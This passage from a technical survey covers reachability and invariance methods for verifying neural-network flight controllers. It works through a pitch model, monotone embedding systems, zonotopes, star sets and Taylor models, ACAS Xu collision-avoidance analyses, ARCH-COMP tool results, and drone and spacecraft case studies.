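The lower bound on the pitch rate depends on the upper bound on the angle, because the largest angle pushes the nose down hardest. Two constants, the disturbance's lowest value w_L and its highest value w_H, replace the unknown disturbance.

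This larger system is monotone, in the sense that a box that contains another at the start continues to contain it. This follows from the no-overtaking argument for monotone systems. If the inner box's q_H catches up with the outer box's, the outer box's q_H rises at least as fast, because its α_L is no higher and its w_H is no lower. The same argument applies to the other three ends.

A single real trajectory can be treated as a box of zero width. When the lower and upper bounds are equal and both use the actual disturbance, the four equations reduce to the pitch model's two. This zero-width box starts inside the full box, so it stays inside. The same holds for every starting state in the box and every allowed gust history, so one simulation of the embedding system bounds all the resulting trajectories. For six state variables, the embedding system has 12 equations. Unlike the corner method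 for linear systems, it also works for nonlinear systems.

Abate and Coogan cite a proof that a decomposition function exists for every system whose rates satisfy a mild smoothness condition. The best one, called tight, takes the lowest or highest value of each rate over the matching face of the box. Finding those values usually requires solving a hard optimisation problem repeatedly, so engineers often use looser functions.

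Because such an embedding always exists, Alavi and colleagues write that studying monotone systems "entails limited loss of generality". This is true of soundness, but the bounds can be too wide to be useful, as they are in the pitch model.

### Why the pitch bound grows

Set the disturbance to zero and subtract the low ends from the high ends. The widths of the two intervals then follow

W_α′ = −W_α + W_q
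W_q′ = 4W_α − 2W_q

In the width equations, the −4 has become +4. In the aircraft, too large an angle pushes the nose down, which reduces the angle. In the width equations, uncertainty about the angle increases uncertainty about the pitch rate, which in turn increases uncertainty about the angle. The eigenvalues solve λ² + 3λ − 2 = 0 and are +0.56 and −3.56. The positive eigenvalue makes the width of the bound double about every 1.2 seconds, while the real motion decays at a rate of 1.5 per second.

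With both variables starting between −2 and 2, the angle error behaves as follows:

| Time (seconds) | Bound from the embedding system (degrees) | True range (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±2 | ±2 |
| 0.2 | ±2.07 | ±1.81 |
| 1.15 | ±3.3 | ±0.29 |
| 2.5 | ±7.0 | ±0.03 |
| 5 | ±29 | ±0.001 |

At 1.15 seconds, the two-corner shortcut wrongly gave exactly zero, while the new bound is valid but more than ten times too wide. By 5 seconds, the new bound includes deep stalls, although every real trajectory is back within about a thousandth of a degree of the target. Over 0.2 seconds, it is only about 15% too wide, which is good enough for a safety filter that predicts only a moment ahead.

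The bounds are loose because of the wrapping effect. The real set of states turns and shrinks as it moves, but the embedding system keeps replacing it with an upright box. The box adds corners that no aircraft can reach, such as the highest angle together with the highest pitch rate, and the bound at the next instant has to allow for aircraft starting there. A better decomposition function wouldn't help, because the split by sign is already the tight one for a linear model like this.

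For a two-variable system, the bound shrinks only if the product of the two cross-terms' sizes is smaller than the product of the two damping coefficients. Here the first product is 1 × 4 = 4 and the second is 1 × 2 = 2, so the bound does not shrink. A weaker restoring push, with a coefficient below 2, would make it shrink but would also reduce gust rejection, as noted earlier.

Starting from smaller boxes only delays the growth. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, note that even the tightest embedding can have an error proportional to the size of the starting set. In the pitch model, halving both starting intervals creates four boxes and delays the growth by 1.2 seconds. Keeping the bound within 1 degree at 5 seconds takes 29 pieces per variable, or 841 boxes. At 10 seconds it takes about 226,000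 boxes. With six variables, halving every starting interval would multiply the number of boxes by 64.

### From boxes to hexagons

A better remedy is to find a robustly forward invariant set, which is a set of states that the aircraft never leaves, whatever the disturbance. The proof then covers unlimited time without tracking a bound that grows.

A box is invariant if the motion on every face points inward or along the face. Abate and Coogan show that this can be checked with one evaluation of the embedding system. The box passes if no lower bound is decreasing and no upper bound is increasing. If the decomposition function is tight, a box that fails this test is not invariant.

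In the pitch model, again without disturbance, no upright box |α| ≤ a, |q| ≤ b with a and b positive is invariant. Invariance requires α̇ ≤ 0 on the face α = a, where α̇ can be as high as −a + b, so b must be at most a. It also requires q̇ ≤ 0 on the face q = b, where q̇ can be as high as 4a − 2b, so b must be at least 2a. These conditions contradict each other because a is positive.

A linear change of coordinates turns boxes into parallelograms, and some systems with no invariant box have an invariant parallelogram. An oscillating system with two states and eigenvalues −σ ± iω has one only if its damping ratio, ζ = σ/√(σ² + ω²), is at least 0.707. A ratio of 0 means the oscillation never dies out, and a ratio of 1 means the system no longer oscillates.

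To see why, scale the new coordinates so that the parallelogram becomes a square reaching from −1 to 1 both ways, and write the system as

y₁′ = −a·y₁ + b·y₂
y₂′ = c·y₁ − d·y₂

The motion points inward on every side of the parallelogram only if the coefficients satisfy a ≥ |b| and d ≥ |c|. The change of coordinates doesn't change the eigenvalues, so a + d = 2σ and ad − bc = σ² + ω². Since |bc| is at most ad, σ² + ω² is at most 2ad. Two numbers that add up to 2σ have a product of at most σ², so 2ad is at most 2σ². Hence ω is at most σ, or equivalently, ζ is at least 1/√2, about 0.707. The pitch model has σ = 1.5 and ω = 1.94, so its damping ratio is 0.61 and no parallelogram is invariant.

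More faces solve the problem. Use the coordinates z₁ = α and z₂ = (0.5α + q)/1.94, which engineers call modal coordinates. In them, every state moves toward the centre at 1.5 times its distance while circling the centre at 1.94 times its distance. Draw a regular polygon with m sides, each at distance h from the centre. At the middle of a side, the circling motion runs along the side. Toward one corner it carries the state outward, most strongly at the corner itself, where the outward speed is 1.94·h·tan(180°/m). The pull toward the centre supplies an inward speed of 1.5h along the whole side. The polygon is therefore invariant if

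tan(180°/m) ≤ 1.5/1.94 = 0.775

A regular hexagon passes, since tan 30° = 0.577, but a square fails, since tan 45° = 1. A pentagon also passes narrowly, but a hexagon's sides come in parallel pairs, so three intervals describe it.

Damping ratios below 0.707 are normal in aircraft. The pitch model is a simplified version of the short-period mode, the quick oscillation of angle of attack and pitch rate. US military handling-qualities standards have accepted short-period damping ratios from about 0.35 to 1.30 for their best rating in demanding phases of flight. An aircraft with a damping ratio between 0.35 and 0.707 can therefore meet the standard even though no invariant box exists in any linear coordinates. At 0.35, a regular polygon in modal coordinates needs at least nine sides to be invariant, or ten if the sides come in parallel pairs.

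The hexagon also remains invariant under gusts if it is large enough. With two of its sides at α = ±h and disturbances of up to 1 degree per second squared, h must be at least 1.17 degrees. From rest, the worst sequence of such gusts pushes the actual angle error to only about 0.2 degrees. The hexagon therefore gives a bound that always holds but is almost six times too large, and adding sides would tighten it.

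### Putting the network into the embedding system

With a neural network in the loop, the bound depends on when the analysis combines the network with the plant. Jafarpour and colleagues explain this with a linear controller, for which the arithmetic is easy to check:

x₁′ = −2x₁ + x₂
x₂′ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, with u = −3x₁ − 3x₂

The goal is to find an invariant box |x₁| ≤ a, |x₂| ≤ b. The crudest method computes the range of u over the whole box and treats u as a disturbance that can take any value in that range. At x₂ = b the real controller pushes x₂ down, but the analysis must also allow u = +3b, the command the controller gives at the opposite face, x₂ = −b. With x₁ = 0, this makes x₂′ = +b, so the state leaves the box. This happens for every b > 0, so no box passes, even though the plant is stable without the controller and settles faster with it.

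A better method bounds the controller separately on each face. On the face x₂ = b, the command is −3x₁ − 3b. The plant's x₁ term contributes at most a and the controller's −3x₁ term contributes at most 3a, so x₂′ is at most 4a − 5b. Together with the condition from the first equation, this certifies boxes with a/b between 0.5 and 1.25. A third method adds x₁ and −3x₁ before bounding anything. Their sum, −2x₁, contributes at most 2a, so the certified range of a/b widens to between 0.5 and 2.5.

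For a network, the straight-line bounds described earlier replace the controller's formula. The second method applies them separately to each face of the interval box. The third substitutes their slopes into the plant's equations before separating positive influences from negative ones. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that for linear plants the third method's bounds are never looser than the second's.

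For nonlinear plants, the third method also needs bounds on how strongly the plant responds to its state and commands, and these bounds loosen as the box grows. On a four-state model of a bicycle steered by a neural network with two layers of 100 units, the third method was more accurate over short times but lost accuracy over longer ones. Keeping the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds at each step worked better than either method alone.

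They also tested a two-state model of position and velocity, controlled by a small network, and divided the starting set into pieces. Bounding five time steps took 1.76 seconds and gave a final region with an area of 0.0099. The closest competing method took 3.15 seconds and gave an area of 0.010. Other tests included a cruise-control system over 5 seconds and a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables, but none of the tests involved an aircraft.

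### Invariant sets with a network in the loop

*Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) uses the same bounds to look for invariant sets. Once a candidate box passes the one-evaluation test, running the embedding system forward from it gives a series of invariant boxes, each inside the last, and every trajectory that starts in the first box ends up in or next to the smallest. Running the system backward gives larger invariant boxes until the test fails. A linear change of coordinates extends the method to parallelotopes, the higher-dimensional version of parallelograms.

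Their test system has eight state variables and models two vehicles moving in two dimensions. A network with two layers of 100 units steers the leader, and a conventional controller makes the other vehicle follow it. The team trained the network on 5.7 million examples of an optimising controller's outputs. Verifying the first invariant set took 0.38 seconds, and computing all 93 nested sets took 40.28 seconds.

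The result is fast to compute but limited in two ways. The first set is small, keeping the leader within 0.06 units of its resting position in an arena whose obstacles have a radius of 2.25. The eight eigenvalues used to choose the coordinates were also all real and negative, from −6 to −0.93, so nothing oscillates and a parallelotope can work. An aircraft with the damping of the pitch model would fail the same test in any coordinates.

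The closest model to an aircraft in this line of work is Abate and Coogan's five-state quadrotor drone, which flies in a vertical plane under a conventional controller with no network. All its eigenvalues near hover were real and negative too. The invariant set they found has zero width in three of its five directions, so it allows errors in height and vertical speed but excludes any tilt or sideways motion.

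Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, extend the test to polytopes, shapes with any number of flat faces. They add variables so that the polytope becomes a box in a higher dimension, which they call lifting. For the pitch hexagon, the lifted variables could be

p₁ = z₁
p₂ = 0.5z₁ + 0.866z₂
p₃ = −0.5z₁ + 0.866z₂

each between −h and h. Treating the three as independent would ruin the proof. In these variables the first equation is p₁′ = −1.5p₁ + 1.94(p₂ + p₃)/√3. On the face p₁ = h, p₂ + p₃ could reach 2h, which gives an outward speed of 2.24h against an inward 1.5h.

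But p₁ always equals p₂ − p₃, so p₂ is h larger than p₃ on that face. Since p₂ can't exceed h, p₃ can't be positive. The sum is then at most h and the outward speed at most 1.12h, so the face passes. Harapanahalli and Coogan build this step into the embedding system. On each face, an algorithm uses the relations between the lifted variables to shrink their intervals before computing any rates.

Their example shows that the problem goes beyond oscillation. In x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = u, where x₁ is a position and u a force, no controller can make an upright box invariant. At the corner (1, 1) the position is increasing, and the force can't change that immediately. Requiring x₁ + x₂ to lie between −1 and 1 as well cuts off this corner and the opposite one. With u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, the resulting hexagon passes the test.

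They then make the test part of training. For each face, the training program adds a penalty if the computed motion points outward or has too little inward margin. When all faces pass, the penalty disappears and training continues on the controller's ordinary task alone. The program also adjusts how the lifted equations behave where the relations between the variables don't hold. The bounds include such points even though real trajectories never reach them, and Harapanahalli and Coogan found the adjustment crucial in practice. The program repeats the full test as it trains, so it stops with both a controller and a proof. By contrast, the interceptor drone was trained with a stall penalty, but nothing enforced the limit afterward.

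One experiment used a three-state model of a Segway and allowed each of 11 physical parameters to be off by up to 2%. Preparing the code took 139 seconds, and training took 11.4 seconds. A rival method, FI-ODE, which checks samples along the set's boundary, took 2,758 seconds. In an earlier version of the paper, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024) split that figure into 139 seconds of training and 2,619 of verification. But FI-ODE's invariant set was about 100 times larger in volume, or nearly five times wider in each direction if the shapes were alike. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect this is because FI-ODE can adjust the shape of its set during training, whereas their method keeps the polytope fixed.

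The other experiment was about scale. A platoon of vehicles shared one network with three layers of 32 units, and disturbances could change each vehicle's acceleration by up to 10%:

| Vehicles | State variables | Lifted variables | Preparation (seconds) | Training (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 35.8 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 64.4 | 57.7 |
| 16 | 32 | 48 | 128 | 170 |
| 22 | 44 | 66 | 264 | 408 |
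| 28 | 56 | 84 | 478 | 1,040 |

From the smallest platoon to the largest, the number of state variables grew sevenfold and the total time about 36-fold, whereas a grid with only ten points per variable would have grown by a factor of 10⁴⁸. Invariance was the only training goal, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well such a controller would do its job. The platoon is also an easier case than most aircraft, since each vehicle has simple dynamics and interacts with only a few neighbours. For an aircraft, engineers would have to choose faces that suit its oscillations, because the training method doesn't choose them.

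The invariance tests also assume that the network receives the exact state and updates its command continuously. Measurement error is fairly easy to include, and Harapanahalli and colleagues do so by enlarging the box they give to the network verifier by the largest possible sensor error. Delay between updates is harder to include, because a flight computer that runs 50 times a second holds each command for 0.02 seconds while the aircraft keeps moving. Jafarpour and colleagues handle held commands directly when they bound the network face by face, but the tighter method, which combines network and plant first, needs an extra bound on the error that builds up between updates.

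## Reachability analysis over a fixed time

Forward reachability analysis propagates a set of starting states through the closed loop, one control step at a time, up to a chosen deadline. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the aircraft is safe until that deadline. The embedding system does this with axis-aligned boxes, and its bound on the pitch model grew even as the real motion died away. The methods below use shapes that rotate and shrink with the motion, which takes more computation but keeps the bounds much closer to the true range.

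Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, write the exact sets as

R_0 = X_0
R_{t+1} = f(R_t; π)

where X_0 is the set of starting states and f is one step of the plant under the controller π. In practice, tools compute over-approximations of these sets.

### The steps for one cell

A cell is a small set of starting states, usually a box. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, analyse controllers that update at regular intervals and choose from a fixed list of commands. For one cell, the procedure is roughly this:

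1. Choose the cell and the command in force at the start.
2. Enclose every state the plant can pass through before the next update.
3. Compare that enclosure with the unsafe set. If they overlap, the cell is unproved.
4. Bound the network's outputs over all the states it might read, and list the commands it might choose.
5. Start a separate branch for each of those commands and return to step 2, until the deadline.
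6. If any branch overlapped the unsafe set, cut the cell into smaller pieces and analyse each one.

If the network's output is continuous, like an elevator angle, step 4 gives a range of commands and the analysis doesn't need to branch.

Five possible commands at each of 20 updates could produce 5²⁰ branches, about 95 trillion, so Clavière and colleagues merge the branches that lie closest together. The merged set contains both originals, which keeps the analysis sound, but it also contains states that were in neither.

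Step 2 has to cover the time between updates as well as the updates. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each will cross a zone 1,000 feet wide in about 0.4 seconds, so a check once a second can miss the crossing.

Cutting a cell into pieces tightens the bounds on both the network and the plant, so the pieces often pass where the whole cell failed. If a state in the cell really does lead to a crash, at least one piece will fail however finely the tool cuts. For nonlinear plants the exact reachability question is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. A tool therefore needs a limit on cutting and must sometimes return "unknown".

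### Local results and whole envelopes

A proof for one cell applies only to starting states in that cell, and only for the time analysed. It might establish, for example, that an aircraft stays within its limits for five seconds if it starts at 150 to 155 metres per second, with an angle of attack of 4 to 5 degrees and its other variables in similarly narrow ranges.

If the cells cover a region without gaps and every cell passes, every starting state in the region is safe for the same length of time. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each of five variables into 20 ranges gives 20⁵, or 3.2 million, cells. At one second per cell, checking them takes 37 days on one processor, or less than an hour on a thousand, because each cell can be checked independently. Twelve variables would need about four quadrillion cells, so a uniform grid is impractical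 for a full aircraft model. Splitting only the cells that fail helps a great deal, but it doesn't remove the exponential growth.

The time limit is harder to overcome than the number of cells. If every cell's final set lies inside the proved region, the argument applies again from there and so covers unlimited time, but a fixed-time analysis does not require the final sets to lie in that region.

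Another kind of local result covers the neighbourhood of one planned trajectory. In *Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compute a tube around the plan that contains every deviation the allowed disturbances can cause. If the tube misses all the obstacles, the plan is safe to fly. In flights of a real quadrotor, the tube contained every measured attitude error. The flights mainly check the assumed disturbance limits, since the mathematics guarantees that the tube contains every deviation if those limits hold. The controller is conventional, and each new plan needs a new tube.

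### Keeping the command tied to the state

Suppose a plant and its controller are

x⁺ = x + 0.5u, with u = −x

where x⁺ is the state after one step. Substituting gives x⁺ = 0.5x, so the state halves every step. Now suppose a tool first bounds the command and then treats it as independent of the state. If x is between −1 and 1, so is u, and the tool has to allow x = 1 together with u = 1. The bound on x⁺ is then ±1.5, and it grows by the same factor at every later step.

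The real controller never commands +1 at x = 1. The same looseness kept every box from passing the invariance test when the analysis treated the command as a disturbance. Everett and colleagues avoid it by substituting the network's straight-line bounds into the plant's equation. In this example, suppose the network only imitates u = −x, and its output lies somewhere between −x − 0.1 and −x + 0.1. Then x⁺ lies between 0.5x − 0.05 and 0.5x + 0.05. The half-widths of the sets develop as follows:

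| Step | True set for u = −x | Command treated as independent | Straight lines, with an error of up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 58 | 0.10 |

The straight lines leave a permanent uncertainty of 0.1, but it doesn't grow. The independent bound is useless after a few steps. It started from exact limits on the command, so a more accurate network verifier wouldn't have helped.

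An older method, based on semidefinite programming, gives tighter bounds than the straight lines. But the straight-line bounds are so much faster to compute that there is time to split the starting set. With splitting, Everett and colleagues obtained bounds five times less conservative than the older method's, in 1/150 of the computing time. They also ran their method on a quadrotor and on a system with 270 state variables.

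### Set representations

Straight-line bounds preserve the link between state and command within a step. If the tool then stores the result as a box, it loses the links between the state variables, which is the wrapping effect again. The tool can avoid this by writing every quantity as a formula in the same few symbols and keeping those symbols from step to step.

The simplest shape of this kind is a zonotope. It consists of a centre c and some vectors g₁, g₂ and so on, called generators, and contains every point

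x = c + ξ₁g₁ + ξ₂g₂ + …

with each symbol ξ between −1 and 1. A linear plant multiplies the centre and the generators by a matrix, so the new zonotope is exact. In the pitch model, with both variables starting between −2 and 2, the generators are (2, 0) and (0, 2). After 1.15 seconds without gusts, the angle error is

α = −0.144ξ₁ + 0.146ξ₂

which gives ±0.29 degrees. That is the true range, where the embedding system gave ±3.3.

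The minus sign means that a higher starting angle leads to a lower angle 1.15 seconds later. This made the two-corner shortcut invalid, but the method here handles a negative coefficient like any other and doesn't require knowing in advance which corner produces the extreme.

Disturbances add generators. A gust with one component adds one generator per step, or 250 in five seconds at 50 steps per second. Tools usually limit the number by replacing the smallest generators with a box, which brings back a little of the wrapping effect.

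A star set also allows linear constraints between the symbols. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, define it as all points x = c + Vα for which Cα ≤ d, where α is now a list of symbols and V, C and d are fixed. The constraints allow ReLU units to be handled exactly, by cutting the set where a unit's input changes sign.

Suppose the small network from earlier, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) with x between 0 and 2, is connected to the plant x⁺ = x − y. The second unit switches on at x = 1. Below that, y = x, so x⁺ = 0. Above it, y = 1, so x⁺ = x − 1, which lies between 0 and 1. The exact range of x⁺ is therefore [0, 1]. The earlier linear bounds, x/2 ≤ y ≤ 1, give [−1, 1]. Treating y as independent of x gives [−1, 2], even with the exact range of y.

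Every unit whose sign isn't fixed can double the number of pieces, so 30 such units could produce a billion pieces. In practice, tools start with looser bounds and split only where those bounds fail.

Taylor models handle nonlinear plants. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes a Taylor model as a polynomial plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. For an angle x between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, sin x equals x to within 0.021, so a Taylor model can bound x − sin x within ±0.021, whereas plain interval arithmetic gives ±0.98. Aircraft equations contain many sines and cosines of the attitude angles, so Taylor models tighten the bounds considerably.

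The same representation can cover every moment between two updates. The tool picks a polynomial and a trial error interval, substitutes both into the equations of motion, integrates, and checks that the resulting error lies within the trial interval. For x′ = −x over 0.1 seconds, with a start x₀ between −1 and 1, suppose the tool picks the polynomial x₀(1 − t) and a trial error of ±0.01. Integrating gives an error of at most 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.006, which is within the trial interval, so the enclosure is valid. The true error is at most about 0.0048. If the check had failed, the tool would have tried a wider interval or a shorter step.

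Polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of the symbols, so they can describe curved sets. If the angle in the toy lift curve is α = 15 + 10ξ, which covers 5 to 25 degrees, the lift coefficient is 1.5 − 0.6ξ². Since ξ² is between 0 and 1, the coefficient ranges from 0.9 to 1.5, and the constant term gives its peak in the middle of the interval.

These representations require a formula but not monotonicity, because each one bounds the formula over the whole set instead of evaluating it at chosen points. They also accumulate errors wherever they approximate, because each new error interval is independent of everything else, as the command was in the first example.

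### The ACAS Xu networks in a closed loop

Most verification research on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks has examined single decisions. A typical property is that the network commands a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network can satisfy this property and still command the turn too late, or change its advice partway through the encounter. Only a closed-loop analysis shows whether the aircraft miss each other.

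The proposed design replaces more than 2 gigabytes of tables with 45 networks that total about 3 megabytes. Each network has six layers of 50 units. The system selects a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. The advisories are left or right turns at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn.

Clavière and colleagues studied encounters between two aircraft at the same altitude. The controlled aircraft flies at 700 feet per second and detects an intruder at 8,000 feet. The intruder flies straight at 600 feet per second, and a collision means coming within 500 feet. Treating all possible encounters as one cell proved nothing, so the team divided them into 198,764 cells and split the ones that failed into smaller cells. The analysis proved safety over 20 seconds for 90.3% of the starting conditions. In the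 most critical cases, the intruder approached from the left.

The other 9.7% is unproved, and at least some of it must be unsafe. In this model, a new command takes effect one second after the controller reads the state. If the aircraft meet exactly head-on and the controller orders the strongest turn at the first opportunity, they pass about 485 feet apart, so no controller with these advisories could have kept them 500 feet apart. The coverage figure doesn't show how much of the 9.7% no controller could avoid, how much is due to the network's errors and how much comes from loose bounds, which a regulator would want to know.

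Bak and Tran worked backward from every possible near-collision, computing which states could have led to it one second earlier, then two, and so on. If this chain of states reaches back to a distance of 60,760 feet, where the system first becomes active, an ordinary encounter can lead to a collision. While the turn rate is constant, the motion is linear in the positions and velocity components of the two aircraft, so star sets can represent each backward step of the plant exactly.

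Rounding the state to a grid before passing it to the network avoids the need to bound the network. Each cell then contains a finite number of possible inputs, and a computer can run the network on all of them. This works for any size or type of network. But the analysis covers only the system with rounding, so a proof does not extend to the original system, and a collision found this way has to be replayed on it.

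Even with perfect sensors, instant response to advisories and an intruder that never turns, the proof failed. Refining the grid then revealed collisions with the original networks too. Relaxing these assumptions would not make the design safe, because an intruder that is free to turn may also fly straight. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, the rounded system was provably safe.

This result is stronger than the 90.3% because it covers speeds for the own aircraft from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, whereas Clavière and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds, and because it finds actual collisions. Bak and Tran check for collisions only once a second. A proof of safety could therefore miss collisions between checks, but the counterexamples they found remain valid. The finding applies to networks that compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu and doesn't show that the lookup tables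 are unsafe.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports reachability proofs of safety for two other collision-avoidance systems, both notional and built for research. In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues analyse ACAS Xu by alternating between an exact network verifier and a tool that computes the aircraft's motion forward in time. The second tool learns from simulations how fast neighbouring trajectories separate, so its guarantee is statistical. The combined result is therefore weaker than a proof, even though the network verifier is exact.

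### What current tools can verify

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for verification tools, and one of its categories covers neural networks in closed loops. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 benchmarks, all on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the plant, and immrax is the mixed-monotone tool from Harapanahalli and Coogan. These are the results of the first three on the benchmarks closest to flight:

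| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor height control | 12 | 5 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | violation, 6.8 s | violation, 6.1 s | violation, 1.9 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | proved, 5.2 s | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 7.2 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unknown | no result listed | unknown |

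The quadrotor row shows how much the representation matters. Six of the 12 variables start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CORA proved the property for the whole set without a reported split, while CROWN-Reach divided the set into 1,024 cells. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starts between −0.004 and 0.004, which took about 10 seconds. Making six ranges 100 times narrower reduces the volume by a factor of a trillion, so covering the original set with cells of that size would take about 300,000 years on one machine.

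The airplane model is much simpler than a real airplane. Its mass, moments of inertia and gravity all equal 1, and the network commands forces and moments directly. It has no wing, so it can't stall. All three tools showed that the controller breaks its limits, and in JuliaReach's example it does so within 0.7 seconds.

VerticalCAS, another benchmark, is a collision-avoidance system that advises climbs and descents. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder, is already descending, and must keep a vertical separation of at least 100 feet for ten seconds. If the pilot always responds with the middle permitted acceleration, the system passes at descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and fails at 25.5 and 28.5. With the worst permitted response, it passes only at 19.5.

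The two failures with the middle response reveal little about the networks. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and is descending at 25.5 feet per second will be only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, even if it immediately uses the strongest upward acceleration in the model, a third of g. The requirement is also stricter than avoiding a collision, because the aircraft are 15 seconds from meeting horizontally when the analysis ends.

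How a network was trained can matter as much as the choice of verification tool. In one benchmark, a small robot must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The benchmark provides two controllers of the same size, one trained on sets of states and the other on single points. CORA verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds and the point-trained one in 412 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 25 cells for the first and 640 for the second.

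How a tool models time can change the verification result. The benchmarks hold each command until the network's next update, while immrax assumes that the network updates its command continuously. On a pendulum benchmark, the other three tools proved the property with held commands, but immrax found that the controller fails with continuous ones. Both results are correct for the systems analyzed, but only the result with held commands applies to the benchmark as specified.

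Progress over the past year was modest. The competition reused the benchmarks from the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), and Sasaki and colleagues found the set of solved problems essentially unchanged. JuliaReach became faster, cutting its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. All the networks are small, with at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

The 2018 F-16 ground-collision benchmark is closer to a real aircraft. It has 16 state variables and an autopilot that rolls the wings level and pulls up before the aircraft hits the ground. Its aerodynamic forces come from lookup tables, so a reachability tool has to bound the tables as well as the equations. Researchers have mostly used it for falsification, which means searching for an initial state that leads to a crash. The original autopilot contains no neural network, and the benchmark isn't among the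 12 in the 2026 competition. So far, it therefore provides little evidence that these methods can verify a learned controller on a full aircraft model.

### Drones, from simulation to flight

*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) tests the tools on the real aerodynamics of centimetre-sized gliders modelled on the winged seeds of *Alsomitra macrocarpa*, a tropical climbing plant. The wind carries the gliders, and a neural network steers them along a target path. The team used CORA to analyse the closed loop and Vehicle to state and check properties of the network.

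Their training methods made the controllers more accurate and more robust, but they describe the verification results as "limited in scope and usefulness". They attribute this to systematic limitations of the two tools and to the complexity of the glider's dynamics, which reduced the scale of the reachability analysis. They also found that the glider differs substantially from existing competition benchmarks. Good results on those benchmarks may therefore not predict how the tools would perform on a new aircraft.

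Ordinary Taylor models become hard to handle as variables are added, because the number of polynomial terms grows rapidly. To speed up the analysis, Shen and Chou keep only the linear terms and a few quadratic ones, so each set's representation has a fixed size and a graphics processor can handle many sets at once. In the largest system they tested, which has 72 state variables, the linear part is a table of 72 by 73 numbers. They pass the linear terms straight to the network verifier and back, which preserves the link between state and command. The computation is also differentiable, so a training program can penalise large reachable sets directly. They demonstrated the method on quadrotor tasks and on a robot that pushes objects, and used the sets to choose safer plans during operation.

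*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues, 2026) used reachability analysis to check a drone's commands during flight. A small quadrotor flew through a narrowing artificial canyon in a laboratory while its network was still learning. Before each command took effect, a computer calculated a zonotope of the states the command could lead to. The computer accepted the command only if the zonotope missed the walls and the drone could still return to its current state. Otherwise, a conventional controller took over. Zonotopes can be calculated quickly enough for this, unlike Hamilton–Jacobi methods, which become impractical beyond a few state variables.

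This approach also works when online learning keeps changing the network's weights. The analysis starts from the command the network has just issued, so it needs no bound on the network.

With a fixed worst-case bound on the disturbance, the check accepted 25% of the network's commands in the canyon. When a second learned model instead predicted the disturbance from recent flight data, the check accepted 63%. Each figure is an average over five flights.

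The improvement weakens the guarantee, because the predicted bounds are the mean plus or minus three standard deviations. Even if the disturbance follows a normal distribution and the prediction is perfect, the disturbance falls outside those bounds 0.27% of the time, or about eight times a minute for each component at 50 steps per second. A brief excursion needn't cause a crash, but the set no longer contains every possible outcome. The calculation also relies on a linearised model that holds only for small tilt angles, and on a motion-capture system that measures the drone's position from outside. Hadjiloizou and colleagues state in their abstract that the method doesn't compromise safety, but their conclusion says only that it has the potential not to.

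### Where reachability failed on a satellite

In the ARCH-COMP docking benchmark, one spacecraft approaches another. The benchmark has only four state variables, two for position and two for velocity, and nearly linear dynamics, yet it has stayed unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, a nonlinear requirement that depends on the distance to the target. CORA's simulations looked stable, but the reachable set it computed grew very rapidly. JuliaReach could prove the property after the range of starting velocities was halved.

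Mandal, Amir and colleagues, in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, tried to prove a different property, that the spacecraft eventually arrives, on a version of the same problem. They tried three forms of reachability analysis, and all three failed, even though the network had only two hidden layers of 20 units.

The forward version searched for a sequence of sets that starts around the spacecraft and ends inside the docking region, but found none. The backward version started from the docking region and searched for states certain to lead there, but it was hard to make each earlier set large enough to be useful.

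In the third version, they divided positions up to 10 metres and velocities up to 1.6 metres per second into cells, and drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could reach the second in one step. If the arrows never form a loop and never leave the grid, the spacecraft must arrive. But there were still loops when the team made the cells smaller, and every cell had a path that led off the grid.

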